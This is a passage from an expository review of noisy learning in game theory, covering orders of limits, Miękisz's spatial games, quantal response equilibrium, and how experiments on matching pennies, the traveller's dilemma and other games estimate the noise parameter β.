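revisions. The choice of β is a compromise. If β is too low, even the long-run distribution puts too much weight on inferior profiles, and if it is high, the players take longer to reach that distribution. Earlier bounds covered only special classes of games and grew exponentially with 1/ε, while this one grows polynomially with 1/ε. It still grows exponentially with N, which Maddux and colleagues consider unavoidable because finding the maximum of an arbitrary potential is a computationally hard problem.

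The bound is too loose for planning a simulation. For three players with four strategies each, a gap of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.1, it requires β of about 39 and some 10⁷² revisions. When the potential lies between 0 and 1, no barrier can exceed 1, so the real waiting time grows no faster than about exp(β), rather than the bound's exp(4β). In the matching game the potential varies by about N/4, so rescaling it to vary by 1 multiplies β by N/4. If the noise per player is fixed, any bound of this form therefore grows exponentially with the population.

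### Players on a ring

Suppose the players of the matching game stand in a ring and each adds up the payoffs from two neighbours. This is the one-dimensional chain solved earlier, which has no transition at any positive temperature. In a very long chain, neighbours disagree with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)), so the average block of agreeing players has 1 + exp(β) members. That is about 21 players at β = 3 and 22,000 at β = 10. An infinite chain contains infinitely many blocks playing each strategy, and each strategy has a share of 1/2 in the long run, whatever the players' initial strategies.

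A convention is easier to overturn on the ring than in a well-mixed population. One player must make a mistake that loses 2. The players next to the new block then have one neighbour of each kind and are indifferent, so the edges of the block can move round the ring without further loss. The barrier is 2 for any N, whereas in the well-mixed population it grows in proportion to N.

The order of limits matters on a ring even without a transition. If β goes to infinity with the number of players fixed at 100, the players almost always all use the same strategy. If the number of players goes to infinity first, the ring always contains both strategies.

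The ring's lack of a transition depends on the revision process. Leonidov and colleagues also give the QRE equation for a ring, where each player responds to the neighbours' average behaviour instead of their actual choices. In the matching game, its uniform solutions satisfy m = tanh(βm), which has three solutions once β exceeds 1. A modeller who solves for QRE will therefore find persistent conventions that players responding to their neighbours' actual choices would not maintain in a long enough ring.

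### Noise first or population first

Suppose that time goes to infinity first, so that only the long-run distribution matters. One can still take the noise to zero before or after the population becomes infinite. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, proved that the order makes no difference in a well-mixed population with two strategies, under logit choice, uniform mistakes and many other noisy best-response rules. For logit choice, let I(x) be the area under the first strategy's payoff advantage between shares 0 and x. When noise is small and the population large, the long-run probability of share x is roughly

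exp(βN × [I(x) − the maximum of I]).

Taking the limits in either order, or together, gives this rate. In the matching game, I(x) = x² − x, which is 0 at both conventions and −1/4 at an even split, consistent with the barrier of N/4. In the stag hunt, I(x) = 2x² − 3x, which is 0 when everyone hunts hare and −1 when everyone hunts stag, so hare is selected in either order.

The theorem does not cover players who copy others and occasionally switch at random. Sandholm describes how the two orders then give different results in Hawk-Dove games such as Chicken. When all drivers swerve or all go straight, there is nobody to copy who does otherwise, so only a random switch can change anything. In a fixed population, chance eventually takes the drivers from a mixture to one of these uniform states, even without random switches. As random switches become rarer, the population spends nearly all its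 time in the uniform states, neither of which is a Nash equilibrium of Chicken. If the population becomes infinite first, chance no longer takes it to a uniform state, and it stays near the mixed equilibrium. In *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (2012), Sandholm removes the difference by adding at least one player for each strategy who never changes, so that there is always someone to copy.

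With three or more strategies, whether the two orders of limits agree is an open question in general, even for noisy best responses. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, take the noise to zero first and describe the escape from an equilibrium as an optimal control problem whose solution is the most likely path out. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) instead lets the population grow while the noise stays fixed. *Selection problems in Large Deviations in Games under the logit choice protocol* (2020) calls the agreement of the two orders a major open question, and a review of the field, *Large deviations and stochastic stability in population games* (2022), still lists conjectures and open problems for the order that takes the population limit first.

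### Miękisz's spatial games

When players interact only with neighbours, the two orders of the limits can select different equilibria. In a large population at fixed noise, any particular strategy profile has a probability close to zero, because somebody is always making a mistake. Miękisz therefore calls an equilibrium ensemble stable if almost all players use the equilibrium strategy in the long run, and compares this with stochastic stability in a population of fixed size.

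*Long-run behavior of games with many players* (Miękisz, 2005) gives an example on a square grid in which each player has four neighbours and uses log-linear learning. Strategies B and C each earn 2 against themselves and 1 against each other. A third strategy, A, is dominated and earns 0.1 against B and 1 against C. The states in which everyone plays B and everyone plays C have the same potential, so in a fixed population each gets probability 1/2 as the noise vanishes. If the population becomes infinite first, nearly everyone plays C at low noise.

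The difference comes from the number of mistakes that lose little payoff. When everyone plays C, a player who switches to A or B loses 4. When everyone plays B, switching to C loses 4 but switching to A loses 7.6. So there are about twice as many likely mistakes around all C, and each adds to the long-run probability of profiles in which most players use C. Together, these profiles are more likely than the corresponding ones for B by a factor of roughly exp(N exp(−4β)). At β = 2, this factor is 1.03 for 100 players and more than 10¹⁴ for 100,000 players.

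Miękisz then raises B's payoff against itself by a small amount α. B now has the higher payoff, is risk-dominant against C, and is the only stochastically stable strategy. But in a large population, nearly everyone plays C over a range of low temperatures, and the population switches sharply to B at a definite lower temperature. For α = 0.001, the switch comes at β of about 1.46 if only the mistakes of single players are counted. Without the dominated strategy A, nearly everyone would play B at every low temperature.

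The selected equilibrium can also change twice as the population grows, even at a fixed low error rate. Miękisz finds this in the model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, where each player meets one partner per round. With the stag hunt payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 3, a population of four ends up hunting hare, because a single hare hunter pulls the stag hunters' average below 3. A larger population settles on stag, as described earlier. In a still larger one, if players revise almost one at a time, the luck of the pairings averages out and most players return to hare. Lowering the error rate in that population makes most of them hunt stag again. *Stochastic stability in spatial three-player games* reports a related result for games in which three players interact at once. At fixed low noise, large populations in these games hardly ever use some of the stochastically stable strategies.

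All of these results have proofs, but one of Miękisz's best-known claims is a conjecture. It concerns the earlier ring game without a potential, in which logit noise selects C only above a threshold population. When the payoff parameter is exactly 0.5, B is stochastically stable for any number of players. Miękisz conjectures that if the noise is instead small but fixed and the population is large enough, nearly everyone plays C. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* again argues by counting mistakes. The most likely mistake has probability of order exp(−3β) when everyone plays C and exp(−4β) when everyone plays B, so C has more profiles close to it. Monte Carlo simulations support the conjecture.

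No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared since. The proof for the grid uses the Gibbs distribution, which this game lacks. Sandholm's theorem covers only two strategies in a well-mixed population, so it does not settle the conjecture either.

### How two papers from 2026 order the limits

Hiura, Koike and Kanazawa (2026), in *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game*, take the population to infinity first. Each player holds one of two opinions and controls how often it flips. The game penalizes players for disagreeing with the majority and for the effort of controlling their flips. Temperature multiplies the effort penalty, and players discount future penalties at a rate r. Unlike players in log-linear learning, they look ahead, and each one's plan is a best reply to the future path of the whole population.

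With J now measuring the pressure to conform, an even split is the only stationary equilibrium up to β = 2(r + 2)/J. Above this value there are two more, each with a majority for one opinion. If r and J are both 1, the transition comes at β = 6, and at β = 12 the majority is about 95%. The majority's lead at first grows like the square root of the distance from the transition, as in a mean-field magnet, and the whole population comes to share one opinion as the temperature goes to zero. The time the population needs to settle grows without limit close to the transition. The stationary equilibria do not determine which opinion gains the majority. Hiura and colleagues leave finite populations, where the majority can on rare occasions switch from one opinion to the other, to future work.

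Ichikawa (2026), in *Thermal Min-Max Games*, uses "thermodynamic limit" to mean that the number of strategies, not the number of players, goes to infinity. There are only two players, one trying to minimise a payoff and the other to maximise it. The payoffs are random, and each player has a separate temperature. Ichikawa first lets both numbers of strategies go to infinity in a fixed ratio, then takes the maximiser's temperature to zero, and finally the minimiser's. Because the maximiser's reply becomes exact before the minimiser's choice does, the minimiser minimises the true worst case, and the limit is the payoff at a Nash equilibrium.

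Adding strategies while noise remains can keep play away from the best strategy, as the convergence theorem's conditions showed. Ichikawa avoids this by applying the noise to the choice of a whole mixed strategy and scaling the payoffs up as the number of strategies grows. When both players have the same number of strategies, the theory predicts that each uses about half of them in a typical zero-noise equilibrium. The derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from physics that extends a formula for whole numbers to other values without a general proof that this is valid. In Ichikawa's numerical experiments, the predictions closely match the results for games of moderate size.

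## What experiments show about the two limits

Experimenters cannot observe or set β, so they estimate it from people's choices. An estimate shows how noisy play was in one experiment. To learn what would happen with less noise, researchers have to compare experiments with different payoffs, stakes or amounts of practice.

### Estimating β from choices

Researchers usually estimate β by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If N_i players chose strategy i, and the logit QRE gives that strategy probability P_i(β), the estimate is the β that maximises Σ N_i ln P_i(β).

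For a single choice between two options whose payoffs differ by a known amount g, the estimate is

β = ln(f/(1 − f)) / g,

where f is the share of people who chose the better option. With g = 1 and f = 73%, β is 1. If everyone chooses the better option, the estimate is infinite. If half do, it is zero, and it stays at zero if fewer than half do, because β cannot be negative. An estimate of zero can therefore come from people who choose at random or from people who mostly choose the worse option.

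In a game, each player's payoffs depend on how the others choose. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) compares two ways to account for this when fitting the logit rule. Gambit follows the principal branch and finds the point on it with the highest likelihood. A quicker method, from Bajari and Hortaçsu, calculates each strategy's expected payoff from the observed frequencies and fits the rule to those payoffs without solving for an equilibrium.

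Both methods give imprecise estimates when samples are small. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each with a true β of 1.5. The estimates along the branch averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and those from the quicker method averaged 1.35. When Turocy lowered the true β to 0.25, at least a quarter of the estimates were exactly zero.

### McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates

In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit QRE to several published experiments, including Jack Ochs's asymmetric version of matching pennies. The row player earns 4 if the outcome is up and left and 1 if it is down and right, and the column player earns 1 in the other two cases. At the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses up half the time and the column player chooses left a fifth of the time.

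Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, describe the design. Sixteen subjects played the game, keeping the same role throughout and meeting opponents at random. Ochs paid them in lottery tickets. In McKelvey and Palfrey's conversion to 1982 money, the row player's larger prize was worth about 1.1 cents per play. Turocy repeated the estimates with both methods:

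| Periods | Row chose up | Column chose left | β along the branch | β from observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 0 |

In the branch estimates, players seem to cool towards the Nash equilibrium as they gain experience. But the last estimate rests on only four periods, and it does not mean that play was close to the equilibrium. At every positive finite β, the logit QRE of this game has the row player choosing up more than half the time. The subjects chose up less than half the time, so the best fit lies at one of the two ends of the branch, uniform play or the Nash equilibrium, where the probability of up is exactly one half. The column players' 28.5% is closer to 20% than to 50%, which favours the Nash end.

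The quicker method puts the same four periods at the opposite limit. Given how their opponents played, row players would have earned more from up and column players more from left. Both groups chose the more profitable option less than half the time, so the estimate is zero.

Turocy entered the data as if 128 pairs had played in each period, when there were only eight. This multiplies every count by the same number, so it does not affect the estimates. It probably explains why Turocy got a log-likelihood of −2796 for the first 16 periods, while McKelvey and Palfrey printed −1747. The printed value corresponds to 1,280 plays, which is the total for eight pairs each playing ten times per period for 16 periods.

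It is less clear whether β rises with experience in the other games in McKelvey and Palfrey's paper. Haile and colleagues note that the best-fitting noise in that paper varies as players gain experience, but they do not say in which direction. McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of β also differ between games, at about 1.3 in one with four strategies and about 0.25 in one with five.

### Payoff changes that leave the Nash equilibrium in place

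In Ochs's game, the row player's Nash probability does not depend on the row player's own payoffs, because it must make the column player indifferent. But under the logit rule, a larger prize for the outcome up and left makes the row player choose up more often. Ochs ran the game with prizes of 1, 4 and 9, and row players did choose up more often when the prize was larger.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber ran similar games with Caltech students in 2000. Goeree and colleagues list the results by session, and averaging over sessions gives:

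| Game | Row's payoffs (up-left, down-right) | Column's payoff for a mismatch | Nash: up, left | Chose up | Chose left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 50%, 10% | 64.2% | 22.7% |
| B | 90¢, 10¢ | 40¢ | 50%, 10% | 63.0% | 24.5% |
| C | 360¢, 40¢ | 40¢ | 50%, 10% | 59.3% | 25.5% |
| D | 40¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 50%, 20% | 55.0% | 32.5% |

When the prize rises from 40 cents in game D to 90 cents in game A, row players choose up more often, as QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. But a single β fits game A poorly. At the best-fitting value, about 0.55 with payoffs in cents, QRE predicts up 69% of the time and left only 11% of the time. When each group is fitted separately to the payoffs it actually faced, β is about 0.05 for row players and 0.43 for column players.

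The traveller's dilemma produces a much larger departure from Nash equilibrium. Two travellers each claim between 180 and 300 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, then gives the lower claimant a reward R and deducts R from the higher claimant. If R is greater than 1, each traveller gains by undercutting the other by 1, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180. Hilbe reports that in an experiment by Goeree and Holt, about 80% of subjects claimed the maximum when R was 5, and that claims approached the equilibrium only when R was large.

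A logit QRE reproduces the effect of R without any change in noise. With β = 0.1 and payoffs in the same units as the claims, the median claim is about 283 when R is 5, and nearly half the players claim the minimum when R is 50. A small reward makes undercutting high claims only slightly profitable, so noisy players often fail to do it and claims stay high. According to Haile and colleagues, Capra and co-authors showed in 1999 that a single noise distribution can account for how behaviour changes with R.

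QRE does not explain why so many people claimed exactly 300. When R is 5, a claim of 299 earns 4 more than a claim of 300 if the opponent claims 300, 5 more if the opponent claims 299, and the same if the opponent claims less than 299. Any rule that gives better strategies higher probability therefore makes 299 more common than 300, so fewer than half the players can claim 300.

Goeree and Holt's coordination game between high and low shows that an option can affect play even if no Nash equilibrium uses it. The column player can take a safe 40, in which case a row player who chose low receives x. Changing x leaves both pure equilibria in place, but in the logit QRE at β = 0.01 the column player takes the safe option about a quarter of the time, so x affects the row player's choice. The row player chooses high 69% of the time when x is 0 and 55% when x is 160. Hilbe reports that x also had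 a decisive influence in the laboratory, where low values favoured the high equilibrium.

### What QRE can rule out

Haile and colleagues object that a good fit in one game may mean very little. As described earlier, they proved that QRE can match any choice frequencies in a single game if the payoff shocks are allowed to be correlated or to have different distributions. Requiring every strategy's shock to have the same distribution does not solve the problem, because the shocks can still be correlated. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. The better option's shock is uniform between −10 and 10. The worse option's shock is 2 higher, except that values above 10 wrap around to the bottom of the range. Both shocks then have the same distribution, but players choose the worse option 90% of the time.

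Goeree and colleagues replied with regular QRE, which restricts the players' responses directly instead of the shocks. It requires four properties:

- every strategy has positive probability;
- probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs;
- raising a strategy's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability;
- a strategy with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

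These conditions rule out most outcomes in asymmetric matching pennies. In the version described earlier, players win or lose 1, except that the row player wins 9 for up and left. Up is better for the row player if the column player plays left more than 1/6 of the time, and left is better for the column player if the row player plays up less than half the time. The conditions therefore allow only outcomes where up is played at least half the time and left is played between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. These make up one sixth of all possible outcomes. Logit QRE with a separate β for each player can reach every outcome inside this region, so data from this game alone cannot show that the logit formula is right.

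Regular QRE also predicts that when the row player's prize increases, the row player will choose up more often and the column player will respond by choosing left less often, as they did between games D and A. If up did not become more common, the column player would have no reason to play left less often. The higher prize would then make up more attractive, so the row player would have to choose it more often, which is a contradiction.

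In other games the conditions rule out much less. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge in another paper that QRE can explain any cooperation rate below 50% in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A stronger test uses the same β in several games. With β = 0.4, logit QRE gives 22% cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma studied by Cooper and co-authors, whose subjects cooperated 20–25% of the time late in the experiment. The same β also fits their battle of the sexes reasonably well. In that game, two players earn 6 and 2 if they choose different strategies and nothing if they choose the same one. Logit QRE predicts that players choose the less favourable strategy 39% of the time, compared with 37% in the data and 25% at the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

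A constant β does not always carry over so well. Haile and colleagues cite work by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed noise distribution predicted behaviour poorly across games. They propose a test that assumes only that the noise has the same, unspecified distribution in two games. The test ranks a player's strategies by how much their expected payoffs rose from the first game to the second, relative to the average. For any number of top-ranked strategies, their combined probability must then not fall from the first game to the second.

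In 2018, Goeree and Philippos Louis dropped both the noise parameter and the assumption of correct beliefs. In their M equilibrium, players choose strategies more often the more they expect to earn from them, and their beliefs need only rank the strategies in the same order as the true expected payoffs. The prediction is a set of outcomes instead of a curve indexed by β. In Ochs's game with a prize of 4, the set covers outcomes where up is played more than 50% of the time and left between 20% and 50%. The first three blocks of his data lie inside this set, but the last does not. Because the theory has no temperature, it does not predict that play will move towards the Nash equilibrium, which lies on the edge of the set.

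### Whether higher stakes lower the temperature

Under the logit rule, multiplying all payoffs by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games A and C test this. At the β that best fits game A, the logit QRE for game C has row players choosing up 55% of the time and column players choosing left 10% of the time, very close to the Nash equilibrium. From game A to game C, the observed share of up moved towards this prediction, from 64% to 59%, but the share of left stayed at about 25%.

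The results also fail Haile and colleagues' test if players care only about expected money. Given how the column players behaved, up earned 13 cents more than down in game A and 62 cents more in game C, yet row players chose up less often in game C. The column players' gain from choosing right also grew, from about 3 cents to 7, but they chose right slightly less often. Either the noise grew with the stakes or the money payoffs do not describe what the players wanted.

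Other experiments suggest that noise can grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues cite a study by Laury and Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, but choices became no less variable. A power rule, which makes choice probabilities proportional to payoffs raised to a fixed power, fitted those data better than the logit rule. Under the power rule, multiplying all payoffs by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged. In centipede games, however, high stakes moved people towards the Nash equilibrium. Two players take turns to end the game or let the prize grow, and at equilibrium the first player ends it at once. Fewer than 10% did so in an early experiment. With thousands of dollars at stake, more players ended the game early, though most first movers still did not end it at once.

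Risk aversion could explain why the column players in game C stayed so far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues assume that a payoff of x gives utility x^(1−r) and estimate r at 0.43 in games A to D. With this r, the row player values 90 cents only 3.5 times as much as 10 cents, so the column player's Nash probability of choosing left is 22% instead of 10%. Multiplying all payoffs by four does not change this figure. In game D, the Nash probability of left is 31%. Both predictions are close to what the subjects did, but the estimate of r comes from the same data, so this is not an independent check.

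A game with safe and risky options provides better evidence. Each player chooses between a safe option that pays 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. The safe option is up for the row player and left for the column player. If players care only about expected money, up and right each have probability 53% in the Nash equilibrium, and right has probability at least 50% in every QRE with exchangeable shocks. If right were below 50%, the row player would do better with down, so up would also be below 50%. But right would then be the column player's better option, so its probability would have to be above 50%, a contradiction.

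Sixty-eight subjects played this game for ten periods, and the column players chose right only 35% of the time. Left was the majority choice in all six sessions, so noise alone cannot explain the result at any level. Adding risk aversion with r = 0.44 can explain it, and also moves the Nash equilibrium to 37% for both up and right. The zero-noise limit therefore depends on how players value money.

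Goeree and colleagues find similar values of r in three sets of experiments, and a somewhat lower value, 0.31, in choices between lotteries made by 80 people, including the subjects who played this game. Ochs's data fit the explanation less well. He had paid in lottery tickets to remove the effect of risk aversion, but the estimate for his data is still 0.42. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed. The parameter may instead measure another reason people give too little weight to large prizes.

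### Wrong beliefs and concern for others

People can also depart from the Nash equilibrium because they misjudge their opponents. In a cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, and the others choose a best reply to opponents they believe think fewer steps ahead than they do. In the traveller's dilemma with R = 5, the best reply to an opponent who claims at random is 290 or 291. A player who expects such an opponent and makes no mistakes in replying would therefore claim far more than the Nash equilibrium of 180. Lowering the noise would not change that claim unless it also corrected the belief.

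*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) combines the two explanations. Players differ in β, and in one version each player believes that nobody's β exceeds some limit. Players with a higher β assume a higher limit. The cognitive hierarchy model is the limiting case in which everyone except the random players responds perfectly to these beliefs. In their experiments, Rogers and colleagues found clear evidence that β differs between people, and evidence in some games that players underestimate their opponents.

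Concern for others can also look like noise. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, models a player who values an opponent's payoff at α times their own. In Cooper's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 8 each and mutual defection 3.5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator nothing. If 22% of the population cooperates, defecting raises a player's payoff by 3.17 on average and lowers the opponent's by 6.83. Anyone with α above 0.46 would therefore cooperate. If 22% of players are that altruistic and the rest are selfish, then even without noise the population cooperates as often as selfish logit players do at β = 0.4.

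As the noise went to zero, cooperation among the selfish players would vanish, by the convergence theorem, but the altruists would go on cooperating. A good fit at β = 0.4 therefore does not show that play would reach mutual defection if people made fewer mistakes.

The same problem affects temperatures estimated from bargaining games. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi used published data from 240 students. Some of them played a dictator game, in which one player divides 100 points, worth €1, and the other must accept. A selfish player gives nothing at zero temperature and an average of 50 points at infinite temperature, so someone who splits the money equally out of fairness can look like a very noisy selfish player. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi found that temperatures from the dictator game predicted offers well in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, and vice versa. But players who are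 consistently generous in both games could produce the same result.

Altruism can also explain the claims of exactly 300 in the traveller's dilemma. If both players claim 300 and R is 5, a player who lowers their claim to 299 gains 4 but costs the other player 6. If α is above 2/3, neither player would do this, so both claiming 300 is a Nash equilibrium of the altruists' game. When R is 50, α would have to exceed 0.96, which fits the finding that claims fall when R is large. But even 2/3 is a high degree of altruism, and it seems unlikely that 80% of subjects had it.

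Practice can change players' beliefs as well as their noise. Hashidate cites a 2024 study of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas by Gill and Rosokha. In that study, players' beliefs about their partners strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience. If an experimenter fits a model that assumes beliefs are always correct, this improvement can appear as a rising β. Even a real rise in β might stop before play reaches the equilibrium, as in Compte's learning model.
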